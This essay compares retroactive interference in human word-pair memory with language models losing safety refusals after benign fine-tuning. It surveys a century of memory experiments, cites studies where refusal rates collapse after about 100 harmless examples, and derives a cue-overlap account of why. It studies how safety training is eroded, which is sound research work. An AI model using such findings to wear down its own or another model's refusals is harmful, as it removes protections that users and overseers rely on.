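# Retroactive interference in human memory as a model of how benign fine-tuning removes safety refusals

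## What do forgotten word pairs and lost refusals have in common?

Retroactive interference occurs when learning something new makes it harder to recall something learned earlier. Psychologists have studied it in people for more than a century, often with lists of word pairs. A similar loss occurs in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to decline harmful requests. After further training on ordinary, harmless material, a model often begins to answer requests it used to decline. The new material contains no instruction to stop declining, just as a second list of word pairs contains no instruction to forget the first.

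According to interference theory, people forget a learned response when they later learn a different response to the same cue. If language models lose refusals under the same condition, a developer could predict which harmless data will cause the loss. Otherwise, forgotten word pairs and lost refusals have little in common.

### Forgetting in word-pair experiments

In *Test delay and change awareness moderate retroactive and proactive memory effects*, Cox, Kelley and colleagues (2026) mention the everyday task of remembering where one parked in the usual parking deck. On Tuesday evening, a driver who uses the same deck every day may struggle to recall Monday's space. The deck is the cue, meaning the thing present at test that calls up a response. Monday's space is the old response and Tuesday's is the new one. If the driver had used a different deck on Tuesday, Monday's space would probably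 be easier to recall.

Psychologists reproduce this situation in the laboratory with the A-B, A-C design. Hulbert and Anderson (2020), in *Does retrieving a memory insulate it against memory inhibition?*, used pairs such as MOSS–NORTH. Participants learn the pair until the cue MOSS (A) brings back the response NORTH (B). They then learn MOSS–DAMP, which keeps the cue but has a new response (C). Finally, the experimenter shows MOSS and asks for the word from the first list. A control group also learns a second list, but its pairs are unrelated to the first list, with new cues and new responses (D-E). Both groups spend the same time on new learning and differ only in whether the second list reuses the old cues, so neither delay nor fatigue can explain a difference between them.

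The effect is easy to produce. In Hulbert and Anderson's first experiment, 32 students learned 24 critical pairs and then a second response to each cue. Practising recall of the second response lowered recall of the first by about 17 percentage points, compared with cues whose second response the students had studied but never practised. That baseline may already have included some interference, because the students had still studied a second response. Cox and colleagues used unrelated pairs as their control. On an immediate test, the odds of recalling a first-list response were half as high when participants had learned a second response to its cue. The difference was absent in a group tested a day later.

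A person gives the same wrong answer, or none, after either response competition or unlearning, so a failed recall does not show which one occurred. In response competition, NORTH is still stored, but DAMP is stronger, so it comes to mind first and blocks NORTH. In unlearning, the stored link between MOSS and NORTH has weakened.

### How a model learns to refuse, and what happens next

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and these weights store what the model has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey with more than 100 expert contributors, describes how developers set them. In pre-training, the model predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds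 of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but does not yet consistently answer some requests and decline others.

Such habits come from post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model example inputs with the responses they want. In reinforcement learning, they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

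In its simplest form, safety training looks much like a list of word pairs. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes a training set that mixes ordinary prompts and answers with toxic prompts paired with safe refusals. Refusals need not be numerous. A share of about 5 per cent is often enough to produce safe responses to roughly 95 per cent of toxic prompts. Training then minimises a quantity called the loss:

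L = − average of log p(y | x) over all training pairs (x, y)

Here x is the input, y is the desired response, and p(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to y given x. Lowering L means raising the probability of each listed response to its own input. In a memory experiment, x would be the cue and y the response.

Developers have other ways to instil refusals. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared plain supervised fine-tuning with training on written reasoning that justifies a safety decision, and with preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. They found that the training method changes how the model computes a refusal. Models that refuse the same request may therefore do so through different mechanisms.

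Pre-training has become so expensive that people who want a model to have a new skill usually fine-tune an existing one, as *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) explains. Fine-tuning can damage the model's older abilities. Researchers call a large loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting, and it can affect safety behaviour as well as knowledge and reasoning.

Benign fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on data with no harmful content. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) also require that the data contain no examples of refusal, which matters for the comparison with memory. One of their experiments has the same three steps as a word-pair study. First, they trained a model on a set of about 10,000 harmful prompts with explicit refusals. Next, they fine-tuned it on 100 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions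 with helpful answers. Finally, they gave it a standard set of harmful requests, and a second language model judged each reply. The attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing, rose from zero to between 59.6 and 67.8 per cent, depending on the collection and on which of two small open models they used.

Guo and colleagues write the objective for benign fine-tuning in the same form as the loss above. The algorithm has no separate setting for safety and no instruction to preserve earlier learning. Only the training pairs change, as the word pairs do when a participant moves from one list to the next.

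### Where the comparison fits and where it strains

Software wraps a user's request in a prompt template before the model receives it. The template is fixed text that includes a marker to open the user's turn, another to open the model's turn, and often a standing instruction about how an assistant should behave. The model receives the template and the request as one input, so the cue has to be the whole input.

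| Word-pair experiment | Language model |
|---|---|
| Cue (A): MOSS | The full input, including the prompt template |
| Old response (B): NORTH | A refusal |
| New response (C): DAMP | A helpful answer |
| Later list | The fine-tuning data |
| Recall test | Harmful requests after fine-tuning |

The top row fits the analogy least well. In the A-B, A-C design, participants see MOSS in both lists, but benign fine-tuning data contain no harmful requests, so the model never sees one paired with a helpful answer. If the request alone were the cue, benign fine-tuning would correspond to a D-E list, the control condition in which all the cues and responses are new. Interference theory would then predict little loss of refusals, far less than actually occurs.

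The comparison holds only if later learning can interfere with earlier learning when their cues are partly the same. Suppose that safety training pairs a request for help with forging a prescription with a refusal, and that fine-tuning later pairs a request for help with baking bread with a recipe. The subjects are unrelated, but both requests are instructions to an assistant, and they may share a template and opening words, such as "Give me step-by-step directions for". Cue overlap is how much the input of the later learning shares with the input on which the earlier response is tested. The closest human equivalent would be a second list of word pairs whose cues resemble those of the first without repeating them.

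Other rows of the table match less closely. Participants are tested on the words they studied, whereas Guo and colleagues took their training prompts and test requests from different collections, so even before fine-tuning, the model refuses test requests because safety training has generalised to new cases. B is more like a habit that covers a whole class of cues than like the single word NORTH. The responses also conflict less directly. NORTH and DAMP are competing answers to the same cue, but a bread recipe competes with a refusal to forge a prescription only in the broad sense that one complies and the other declines.

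### The cue-overlap prediction

The cue-overlap prediction is that a model loses an old response in proportion to the overlap between old and new cues, provided that the new response conflicts with the old one. Fine-tuning should therefore remove more refusals when its inputs share more with the harmful test requests and when more of its responses comply. When the inputs share little with those requests, the model should keep nearly all its refusals.

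Human experiments include a version of each condition. In *The Mechanisms Underlying Interference and Inhibition*, Kliegl and Bäuml (2021) distinguish second lists that pair the old cues with new responses from lists in which everything is new. Some studies add lists that repeat the original pairs, which overlap completely with the first list but don't conflict with it. People typically recall the old responses worse after learning new responses to the same cues than after either alternative. For a model, the equivalent of repeated pairs is later training that again pairs harmful requests with refusals. Overlap would be high, but the refusals should hold.

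To test this claim, a researcher could fine-tune copies of one model, each on the same number of examples and for the same number of steps, varying only how much the inputs share with the harmful requests. If refusals disappear at the same rate however much the inputs overlap, cue overlap does not drive the loss. Heavy loss after training on inputs with a different template, different wording and unrelated subjects would also count against the claim.

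Some loss of refusals at low overlap is consistent with the analogy, since new learning can impair recall even without a shared cue. Kliegl and Bäuml note that people usually recall a list of unrelated words less well after studying more lists than after spending the same time on an unrelated distractor task. A fair test therefore compares fine-tuning sets that differ in overlap, rather than only checking whether some refusals have been lost.

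Measuring overlap is harder. A researcher can count the template, opening words and vocabulary that the texts share, or compare the model's internal representations, the patterns of activity that stand for its inputs. Two requests without a word in common can produce similar patterns, so the two measures will sometimes give different results. Either is defensible if the researcher chooses it before seeing which refusals vanished. Someone who chooses afterward can always find some overlap that explains the losses, so the prediction no longer rules anything out.

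### Changed weights, not crowded prompts

Fine-tuning causes forgetting by changing the model's weights, which affects every later conversation, including those unrelated to the fine-tuning data. Language models also show interference among items within a single prompt, while their weights stay fixed. Researchers call both effects "interference" and have also used the A-B, A-C design to study the kind that occurs within a prompt.

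*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a patient's blood pressure, recorded as 120, then 128, then 125. A model asked for the latest reading should answer 125, but as the number of earlier readings grows, models increasingly return an outdated one. This is proactive interference, in which earlier material harms recall of later material. It occurs without any training and does not persist beyond the prompt.

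Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, tested both directions of interference in 39 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each prompt listed values for 46 categories and updated every category repeatedly. The researchers then asked for either the first or the last value of each category. With 300 values per category, accuracy averaged about 25 per cent for the first value and 3 per cent for the last. Across the full range of list lengths, all 39 models recalled first values better than last ones, though the gap was small in Claude Opus 4.5. People usually show the reverse in comparable word-pair tasks, where new learning interferes with old memories more than the other way round.

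This result does not seem to carry over to fine-tuning. The model learned to refuse before it saw the benign data, yet Guo and colleagues measured a collapse in refusals after 100 examples. Chattaraj and Raj distinguish their subject from forgetting through weight updates, and their tentative explanation applies only within a prompt. They suggest that early items gain influence over everything that follows because each item can draw on earlier items but not on later ones. Fine-tuning examples are not in the prompt when a harmful request comes in, so they affect the response only through the changes they made to the weights.

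## What made people forget in the classic experiments?

Georg Müller and Alfons Pilzecker, the psychologists who named retroactive interference, attributed it to demanding work after learning rather than to shared material. MacLeod's *Interference theory* describes their experiments, published in 1900. People studied a list of paired nonsense syllables. One group then studied a second list or, in some experiments, described three landscape paintings, while another group had nothing to do until the test. The busy group remembered fewer syllables. Müller and Pilzecker concluded that a memory takes time to settle and that demanding work during that time disturbs it. If they were right, a hard task with paintings should cause as much forgetting as a hard task with syllables.

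Later researchers found that the kind of task mattered a good deal. In 1920, Robinson asked 15 people to memorise four-digit numbers for three minutes, then gave them another three-minute task. Memorising more four-digit numbers hurt recall considerably more than multiplying such numbers, studying consonants or poetry, or reading prose. In a similar 1931 study by McGeoch and McDonald, summarised by Cox and colleagues, participants learned a list of adjectives until they could recall it perfectly once. They then spent equally long either resting or learning new material that resembled the adjectives to varying degrees. The more the new material resembled the adjectives, the more of the original list people forgot.

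Similarity is a loose notion, though, and Robinson came to doubt that anyone could measure it well enough to study its effects. Word pairs make the problem easier, because an experimenter can keep the cue the same and change only the response. Most research on retroactive interference in the 1940s and 1950s used lists of word pairs.

### McGeoch's competing responses

In 1932, John McGeoch argued that time by itself explains nothing, so something that happens during that time must cause forgetting. Psychologists had long assumed that memories fade when people do not use them. A 1924 experiment by Jenkins and Dallenbach supported McGeoch's argument, as its two student participants forgot far less over a period of sleep than over a period awake.

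McGeoch attributed forgetting to response competition, in which DAMP displaces NORTH at the test even though the link between MOSS and NORTH is as strong as before. Delprato (1968), in *Short-Term Reductions in Retroactive Inhibition as a Function of Unreinforced Recall*, explains how the theory accounts for people who give no answer. Two responses of nearly equal strength may block each other, or the person may think of the second-list word, recognise it as wrong and say nothing.

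McGeoch also attributed forgetting to changes in conditions between learning and test. People link a response to the room and the situation as well as to the printed word, so a new situation removes part of the cue. By the same reasoning, learning the two lists in different places should protect memory of the first. In 1951, Bilodeau and Schlosberg had people learn both lists in one distinctive room or each list in a different room, and those who changed rooms recalled the first list better. The surroundings are therefore part of the cue, much as the prompt template is part of a language model's input.

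### The search for a second factor

If competition explained all of the loss, wrong answers should rise and fall with forgetting. Each time DAMP beats NORTH, the person should tend to say DAMP, an error psychologists call an intrusion.

Arthur Melton and J. M. Irwin checked this in 1940 by varying how much people practised a second list, up to 40 trials. They used serial lists, in which each item prompts the next, rather than pairs. People forgot more of the first list as they practised the second more, but forgetting then levelled off and dipped slightly at 40 trials. Intrusions also increased at first, but then fell steeply. After heavy practice on the second list, people therefore forgot much of the first but made few intrusions. Melton and Irwin subtracted the forgetting that intrusions could explain and called the rest "Factor X".

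They suggested that Factor X was unlearning. While people learn the second list, responses from the first list keep coming to mind. These responses are now wrong and go unrewarded, so the links that produced them weaken, much as an animal's conditioned response weakens when the reward stops. On this view, the damage happens while people learn the second list, before the test.

Thune and Underwood repeated the experiment in 1943 with the A-B, A-C design and found that the subtraction was unreliable. People had five trials on a list of ten pairs, then 2, 5, 10 or 20 trials on the second list, and began relearning the first list about 20 minutes after they had last studied it. Again, forgetting kept rising with more trials on the second list, while intrusions rose and then fell. But Factor X, calculated by the same subtraction, shrank between two and ten trials and then jumped at twenty. If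 Factor X measured unlearning, it is hard to see why it would shrink as people practised the new responses more.

Competition could also explain Thune and Underwood's results, because practice on the second list makes its words easier to recognise as second-list words. A person who thinks of DAMP and knows that it is wrong will say nothing, so the competition produces no intrusion. Underwood reasoned that if people had eight seconds to answer instead of the usual two, they could reject DAMP and go on to find NORTH. The extra time did not reduce the forgetting, which supported unlearning, although a strong competitor might block a weaker response for eight seconds as well as for two.

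The unlearning account also predicts more interference with the first list than with the second. Competition at the test can impair recall of either list, but only the first can be unlearned, because nothing is learned after the second. In 1941, Melton and von Lackum gave people equal practice on two lists and tested half of them on each list twenty minutes later. Interference reduced recall of the first list more than recall of the second.

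### Barnes and Underwood's test without a clock

To separate the two explanations, researchers needed a test in which competition could not lower recall. Briggs came close in 1954 by showing people a cue and asking for the first response that came to mind. People gave fewer first-list responses as they learned the second list. But the test allowed only one response to each cue, so a person who answered DAMP might still have known NORTH.

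In 1959, Barnes and Underwood asked participants to recall the responses from both lists they had learned. Each list had eight pairs, with nonsense syllables as cues and unrelated adjectives as responses. Participants learned the first list until they got through it once without a mistake. Different groups then had 1, 5, 10 or 20 trials on a second list that paired the same syllables with new adjectives. Finally, everyone saw the eight syllables and had four minutes to write down both adjectives for each.

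Barnes and Underwood designed the test to remove every way in which a stored response could lose out to another. There was room for both adjectives, so nobody had to choose between them. Four minutes gave people time to recall the weaker one after the stronger one came to mind. They also did not have to withhold a word if they were unsure which list it came from. If a first-list adjective was still missing, Barnes and Underwood could argue that the syllable no longer led to it.

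As the number of trials on the second list increased from 1 to 20, people recalled steadily fewer adjectives from the first list and more from the second. The extra time spent on the second list did not explain the decline. According to *One system for learning and remembering episodes and rules* (2024), people still remembered most of the first list, whereas a simple neural network given the same kind of task lost nearly all of it.

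Psychologists widely accepted the result as proof of unlearning. MacLeod notes that Barnes and Underwood thought only the tendency to give the old response had weakened, and that the response was still in memory.

The proof depended on the test being free of competition, and by the mid-1960s several studies had given reason to doubt this. Using the same unpaced test, they found that learning the first list also impaired recall of the second. Unlearning cannot cause this loss, because nothing came after the second list to weaken it. Either some competition remains when people have plenty of time and may give both answers, or another process is involved. If competition remains, the decline in first-list recall no longer demonstrates unlearning.

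Delprato's own experiment weakened the case further. After learning a second list, some participants spent about seven minutes trying repeatedly to recall the first, with nobody telling them whether they were right. If old responses weaken because they come to mind and go unrewarded, more unrewarded recall should weaken them further. Instead, these participants did better on the unpaced test than participants who took it immediately, so at least some of the "unlearned" adjectives were still in memory. Spending the seven minutes on an unrelated task made no difference, and repeated attempts did not help people who had learned only one list.

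### Savings and recovery

People can retain much of a memory they fail to recall, and relearning is one way to detect it. Suppose a person needed ten trials to learn a list, later fails to recall it, and then needs only four trials to learn it again. The saving is six trials out of ten, or 60 per cent. A sound experiment also measures how fast the person learns new pairs of equal difficulty, since people get better at learning lists in general. *Interference and Forgetting*, an encyclopedia entry, describes displaced memories as recognisable and easy to relearn.

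Savings rule out complete erasure, but they do not settle the dispute between competition and unlearning. Relearning would be faster whether the original link was at full strength but blocked by a competitor or had lost half its strength. Recognition tests are not decisive either. In 1914, Heine found interference when people had to recall syllables but not when they only had to recognise them, which suggests that the syllables were intact. But in 1947, Peixotto found interference on a recognition test.

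Some old responses also come back without any relearning. In an experiment Underwood published in 1948, people recalled the second list better than the first five hours after learning both. After two days, they recalled the two lists equally well, because they had forgotten part of the second list and no more of the first. Koppenaal later tested people at seven delays between one minute and one week. They recalled the first list worse than the second at every delay shorter than a day, and about equally well from then on.

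In both experiments, recall of the first list rose relative to recall of the second, which can happen without anyone recalling more first-list words. Koppenaal, who asked for both responses, found no rise in the number of first-list words recalled. Postman, Stark and Fraser did find a rise in 1968. Their participants learned three different responses to each cue and recalled more of the first set after 20 minutes than after 2. In a review of earlier work, the researchers concluded that such a rise appears only under particular conditions.

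Recovery is hard to explain under any theory in which the lost link is gone for good. Melton and Irwin's comparison with animal conditioning explained it better, because a conditioned response that has faded often returns after a rest.

### Osgood's map of similarity

The A-B, A-C design covers only one relation between two lists. In 1949, Charles Osgood plotted all the combinations of cue and response similarity in a three-dimensional graph. One horizontal axis shows how alike the two lists' cues are, from identical to unrelated. The other shows how alike their responses are, from identical through similar and unrelated to directly opposed. The height of the surface above or below zero shows how much the second list helps or harms memory for the first.

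The second list helps most when its cues and responses are both identical to those of the first, because it is then more practice on the same material. It harms most when the cues are identical and the responses are opposed. MacLeod gives Osgood's example of opposed responses, clenching a fist and opening the hand. The ordinary A-B, A-C experiment, with identical cues and unrelated responses, falls between these two extremes, on the harmful side. Both help and harm shrink as the cues become less alike, and when the cues are unrelated, the second list has neither effect, whether its responses match the old ones or oppose them.

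The cue-overlap prediction describes the part of Osgood's surface where the responses conflict. The surface shows whether forgetting increases or decreases as cues overlap more, but Osgood did not measure the rate, so the claim that loss is proportional to overlap goes further than his work.

In 1964, McGovern tested how four kinds of second list affected memory for a first list. Participants learned eight pairs until they made no mistakes, then had 15 trials on the second list. When a word counted only if it was matched to the right cue, participants recalled less of the first list if the second list repeated its cues than if the cues were new. Reusing the first list's responses made no difference, whether they were paired with new cues or rearranged among the old ones. When McGovern counted any first-list word, whatever cue it was written beside, participants who had learned the rearranged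 pairs now scored higher than those whose second list was entirely new. They knew the words well but had lost track of which word went with which cue.

Barnes and Underwood's 1959 study supports another part of the surface. Some participants learned a second response close in meaning to the first. They recalled the first response better than a control group did, and most reported using it to remember the second. Learning a new response to the same cue does not impair recall of the old one when the new response leads back to it.

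### The SAM rule for competition

McGeoch had said that the stronger response wins but had given no way to calculate how often. Mensink and Raaijmakers (1988), in *A Model for Interference and Forgetting*, used a rule from SAM, short for Search of Associative Memory, a mathematical model of how people retrieve memories. Each search of memory draws one item, and the chance of drawing a particular response is its share of the total strength:

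chance of the old response = strength of the old response ÷ summed strength of everything tied to the cue

Suppose that MOSS leads to NORTH with a strength of 3 and, after a little practice, to DAMP with a strength of 1. The chance of finding NORTH is then 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75 per cent. If more practice raises DAMP to 3, the chance drops to 3 ÷ (3 + 3), or 50 per cent. If DAMP reaches 9, it drops to 25 per cent. Retrieval gets worse even though the link to NORTH keeps its strength of 3 throughout.

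The rule also shows why extra time may not remove competition. With DAMP at 9, one search has a 25 per cent chance of finding NORTH. Four independent searches would have a 68 per cent chance, and ten would have a 94 per cent chance. A longer test therefore helps, but a person who gives up after a few searches will still miss words that are in memory. The full model limits the number of searches even on the unpaced test.

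After finding an item in memory, a person must still reconstruct the word from what the search brought up. The chance of success depends on the item's own strength, not on the strength of its competitors, so people can fail to recall a poorly learned word even when nothing competes with it.

Mensink and Raaijmakers simulated Barnes and Underwood's experiment with a model that contains no unlearning. In the simulation, more practice on the second list lowered recall of the first list and raised recall of the second, as it had in people. For McGovern's experiment, the model predicted that people would recall about 5.0 of the 8 first-list words after a second list with new cues and about 2.1 after one with the old cues. The predicted order of the conditions matched the real results.

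Mensink and Raaijmakers chose one set of parameter values that kept their model's results in a plausible range, then checked only whether the curves rose or fell as expected, not whether the scores matched exactly. The model's success shows that the decline on the unpaced test can occur without unlearning. Unlearning may still happen, since a model that included it as well could produce the same decline.

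### Context that drifts

The simple rule leaves out time. If NORTH and DAMP each had a fixed strength, a person would score the same on the test after a minute as after a day. Mensink and Raaijmakers added a second cue, the context, which is everything about the situation and the person's state of mind when they see the printed word.

They treated context as a large set of elements, of which only some are active at a given moment. When a person studies a pair, some of the active elements become part of the memory. Over time, active elements drop out and others take their place. At the test, the context supports a memory to the extent that the elements stored with it are active again. The model multiplies this overlap by the strength of the link from the printed word, then applies the ratio rule to the products.

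Suppose the links from MOSS to NORTH and from MOSS to DAMP both have a strength of 3. Right after the second list, the present context has an overlap of, say, 0.6 with the second list and 0.2 with the first. Multiplying strength by overlap gives 1.8 for DAMP and 0.6 for NORTH, so the chance of finding NORTH is 0.6 ÷ 2.4, or 25 per cent. A day later the context has moved away from both lists, and the overlaps are 0.2 with the second and 0.15 with the first. The products are now 0.6 for DAMP and 0.45 for NORTH, and the chance of finding NORTH has risen to 43 per cent.

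After a delay, the old response gains on the new one because the second list had more contextual support to lose. But both memories have less support than before, so each word is harder to reconstruct once a search has found it. Whether people recall more first-list words after a delay depends on which effect is larger. In the simulations, first-list recall rose under some settings, but the rise disappeared when memories from outside the experiment competed more strongly. In a simulation of the three-list experiment, first-list recall dipped slightly before it rose, so an experimenter who tested at the wrong two delays would have missed the recovery. Mensink and Raaijmakers suggest that this may explain some of the conflicting reports.

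Cue overlap depends on both the printed word and the situation in which people learn it. The word can be the same in both lists while the situation differs, and each affects how strongly the later response competes. Bilodeau and Schlosberg's change of rooms fits this account because a second list learned in a different room shares less context with the first.

### What recent experiments add

Response competition remains the leading explanation. Kliegl and Bäuml conclude in their 2021 review that both retroactive and proactive interference arise because responses from the wrong list compete with the correct one at the test. Their main evidence is that recall of the old response generally falls as people study the new one more often, though the review cites exceptions. The ratio rule and unlearning both predict this fall, so it doesn't favor either explanation over the other.

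In *Beyond Retrieval Competition*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure interference with as little competition as possible. They had 78 students study pictures paired with verbs. In the second list, 24 of the pictures returned with a new verb, and the other pairs used pictures that appeared only once. At the test, students saw a picture and chose between two verbs from the same list. When the correct answer was a picture's first verb, that picture's second verb was not an option.

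Repeating the picture lowered accuracy on the first list from 81 to 75 per cent. On the second list it made no difference to accuracy (75 per cent with repeated pictures and 74 without) but slowed students' answers by about a fifth of a second. Zhang and colleagues infer that later learning had altered the first memories before the test, whereas the older memories only interfered with retrieval of the newer ones. The accuracy results have the same asymmetry that Melton and von Lackum reported in 1941.

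Zhang and colleagues' inference is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. Seeing the picture could still have brought the second verb to mind, even though the verb was not on the screen, and they accept that some competition may have remained. They found strong evidence of a loss on the first list, but an additional statistical analysis was inconclusive on whether the effect of repeating a picture differed between the lists.

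Cox and colleagues studied what people notice in experiments where second-list pairs such as FRUIT–APPLE replaced first-list pairs such as FRUIT–JUICE. After a day, the interference had disappeared, but people also recalled less of the first list overall, including the control pairs. The result looks like the recovery that Underwood and Koppenaal described, but the gap between the replaced pairs and the control pairs could have closed without people regaining any lost words.

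The average also combined two opposite effects. At the test, participants said whether the word paired with each cue had changed and, if so, tried to give the other word. When they remembered the change and could give the second word, they recalled the first word more often than control words. This advantage was larger after a day than on the immediate test. When they did not remember the change at all, they recalled the first word less often than control words at both delays. These comparisons can mislead because an easily remembered pair tends to produce both a correct answer and a memory of the change.

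A further experiment avoided that problem by changing what people did during the second list. Half of the 80 participants were asked to press a button whenever a cue appeared with a new response, and then type the old response. A day later, their odds of recalling a first-list word were about 2.7 times as high for cues with a changed response as for control pairs. The other half, who did neither task, showed no reliable difference. In both groups, the changed pairs had identical cues and conflicting responses.

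Much of the benefit probably comes from practice in retrieving the old word, since only cues with a changed response gave people a reason to retrieve it. Kliegl and Bäuml describe another possible source. Someone who recalls JUICE while learning APPLE can store the two words together, along with their order, so that either word later helps them recall the other. A repeated cue creates competition at the test, but during the second list it also reminds people of the old response and gives them a chance to strengthen it.

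## Why would a neural network forget by cue overlap?

A person who sees an old cue paired with a new response may recall the old response and so strengthen it. Ordinary neural network training has no such recall step. It only reduces the error on the current example, and any effect on earlier responses is a by-product. In the simplest kind of model, a few lines of algebra give the size of that effect, and the cue-overlap prediction follows.

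### One training step

Let a model describe each input as a list of numbers, x, with one number for each feature an input can have. A second list, w, holds one weight per feature. To produce an output, the model multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = w·x

Suppose that x1 is an old input and the model already gives the right output for it. Training now turns to a new input, x2, and the output y2 that should go with it. The error on x2 is y2 − f(x2). Training by squared error moves the weights in the direction that shrinks the square of this error fastest:

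change in w = (learning rate) × (error on x2) × x2

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. Only the weights of features present in x2 move. But x1 may contain some of the same features, and then its output moves too:

change in f(x1) = (learning rate) × (error on x2) × (x1·x2)

If every feature is either present (1) or absent (0), x1·x2 is the number of features the two inputs share, or their cue overlap. The error on x2 measures conflict, the distance between the model's current output for the new input and the training target. If either factor is zero, the old response does not change. For a given error, forgetting is proportional to overlap. Osgood's surface has the same shape in this region but does not specify how fast forgetting increases with overlap.

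The rule for changing the weights is older than modern neural networks. Gluck, Bower and Hee note that it has several names, including the delta rule and the Rescorla-Wagner conditioning rule. When Melton and Irwin compared unlearning to the fading of a conditioned response, they were therefore close to the arithmetic that engineers later used.

### A refusal and a maths problem

Let the output be a refusal score, where 1 is a firm refusal and −1 is full compliance. A harmful request has two features, "request format" (weight 0) and "forgery" (weight 1), so its score is 1. A maths problem has the features "request format" and "arithmetic", both with weight 0, so its score starts at 0. Training pushes that score to −1.

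Each step lowers the two weights of the maths problem equally. When both reach −0.5, they add up to −1, so the error is zero and training stops. The harmful request also contains "request format", so its score is now −0.5 + 1, or 0.5.

Now suppose the maths problem has four features, three of which the harmful request shares. Training spreads the change over all four, so each weight ends at −0.25. The harmful request's score falls by 0.25 for each shared feature, from 1 to 0.25. If the two inputs share no features, its score stays at 1.

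In each case the loss equals the fraction of the maths problem's features that also occur in the harmful request. That fraction can't exceed 1, so the score never drops below 0, and overlap of this kind weakens refusal without reversing it. Whether the weakening matters depends on the score below which the model answers instead of refusing. A model that refuses only above 0.4 would still refuse in the first case but answer in the second.

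More varied data makes the forgetting worse. Suppose training uses nine maths problems that share a format, and each has its own topic feature. Every problem lowers the format weight, but only one problem lowers each topic weight. The format weight ends at −0.9 and each topic weight at −0.1, which leaves the harmful request at 0.1.

The example favours the prediction by starting the maths problem at 0, as if the model had no tendency to answer or decline. A finished chat model already answers maths problems, so its score would begin near −1, the error would be close to zero and the equation would predict almost no loss. In real fine-tuning, most of the error presumably comes from the exact wording of the answers, spread over thousands of output numbers. The simple derivation gives no reason to expect those errors to line up with the difference between complying and declining.

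### Overlap inside a large network

A language model has many layers of weights, and its output is not a weighted sum of its inputs. For a small enough step, though, the equation keeps its form. Each input has a gradient, a list with one number for every weight in the network, recording how much the output would change if that weight increased slightly. The change in the old output is then approximately

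(learning rate) × (error on x2) × (gradient at x1 · gradient at x2)

In the linear model, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is the input x, so overlap between gradients is the same as overlap between inputs. In a large network, two inputs overlap if their outputs depend on the same weights in the same way, and this overlap can grow or shrink during training because the gradients change.

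When overlap is measured between gradients, it predicts forgetting almost by definition, because a small training step can change an old output only through that overlap. The testable claim is that features a developer can inspect beforehand, such as a shared template or similar wording, indicate how much the gradients overlap, and they sometimes don't.

### McCloskey and Cohen's simulation

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen tested how badly a network forgets. In their first experiment, described in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a small network learned the 17 single-digit sums that include a 1, such as 4 + 1, and then the 17 that include a 2. Within five rounds of training on the new sums, accuracy on the old ones dropped from 100 to 20 per cent. Five rounds later it was 1 per cent, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of them right.

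McCloskey and Cohen then simulated Barnes and Underwood's word-pair experiment. As McLaren (1993) describes the design in *APECS*, the network's input had one part for the nonsense syllable and another for the list, so that "list 1 + dax" should produce "regal" and "list 2 + dax" should produce "keen". After the network had learned both lists in turn, "list 1 + dax" produced "keen". People forgot about half of the first list at worst, but the network forgot nearly all of it after minimal training on the second, before it had learned the new responses. McCloskey and Cohen tried more hidden units (the units between input and output), different learning rates and extra practice on the first list, but none of these brought the network close to human performance.

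The network had room for both lists, since it learned both perfectly when McCloskey and Cohen alternated between them. According to McLaren, the first list would survive only if some hidden unit responded to the syllable and the list together, and training on one list at a time does not require such a unit. "Dax" alone is enough to produce "regal" until the second list is introduced, when the weights from "dax" have to change.

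McLaren changed the training rule so that it gave each pair its own hidden unit and then protected that unit's connections. With the same inputs and responses, the modified network learned the second list and still gave the right answers for the first. Because the change both separated the pairs and protected old weights, the result can't show which of the two prevented forgetting. French's own experiments provide more direct evidence about overlap. A procedure that left only a few hidden units active for each input reduced forgetting considerably, as long as the network did not have too many patterns to learn.

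The equation therefore fits small networks well but exaggerates forgetting in people. French mentions one proposed reason, that the brain stores new experiences in the hippocampus and passes them gradually to the cortex. Some animals may forget more severely than people. Rats that had learned to expect food after 40 seconds, and then after 8, took as long to relearn the 40-second interval as if they had never learned it. Rats that had learned both intervals together switched back to it quickly.

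Language models also differ from these small networks, most obviously because they are pre-trained. French cites work by McRae and Hetherington in which catastrophic forgetting disappeared once a network had first learned a random sample from a highly regular domain. New items then resembled what the network already knew, so learning them changed it little. Pre-training ought to protect a language model's grammar in the same way, but it may protect refusals less, since they are exceptions to the model's general tendency to answer what a user asks.

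### New plants and an old rule

Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) gave people and networks the same task in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference during continual learning*, and found more agreement between them than McCloskey and Cohen's result would suggest. In task A, the 305 participants learned where six fictional plants grow on a circular planet in summer and in winter. A hidden rule linked the seasons. For one participant, every plant's winter position might be 120 degrees clockwise from its summer position. In task B, participants saw six new plants but were not told that the task had changed. They then returned to the original plants, with no feedback on their winter answers. Each of the three phases had 120 trials.

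Three groups differed only in the rule for task B. It was identical to the task A rule in the Same group, 30 degrees away from it in the Near group and 180 degrees away in the Far group. Holton and colleagues measured interference as the probability that a learner applied the task B rule to the task A plants. This measure is meaningless when the two rules are identical, so they compared only Near and Far. They also trained one small network for each participant, on the same plants that participant saw and in the same order.

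In the Near condition, the networks always applied the new rule to the old plants, so they had completely lost the old rule. In the Far condition, they went back to the old rule with no interference. People showed a milder form of the same pattern. The Near group was more likely than the Far group to use the wrong rule, by 8 to 31 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval). The Near group had also benefited more from prior knowledge when task B began. These figures exclude 28 people who never learned the second rule, and they measure how often people adopted the wrong rule rather than the size of their errors, which was only 30 degrees for a Near participant who switched rules.

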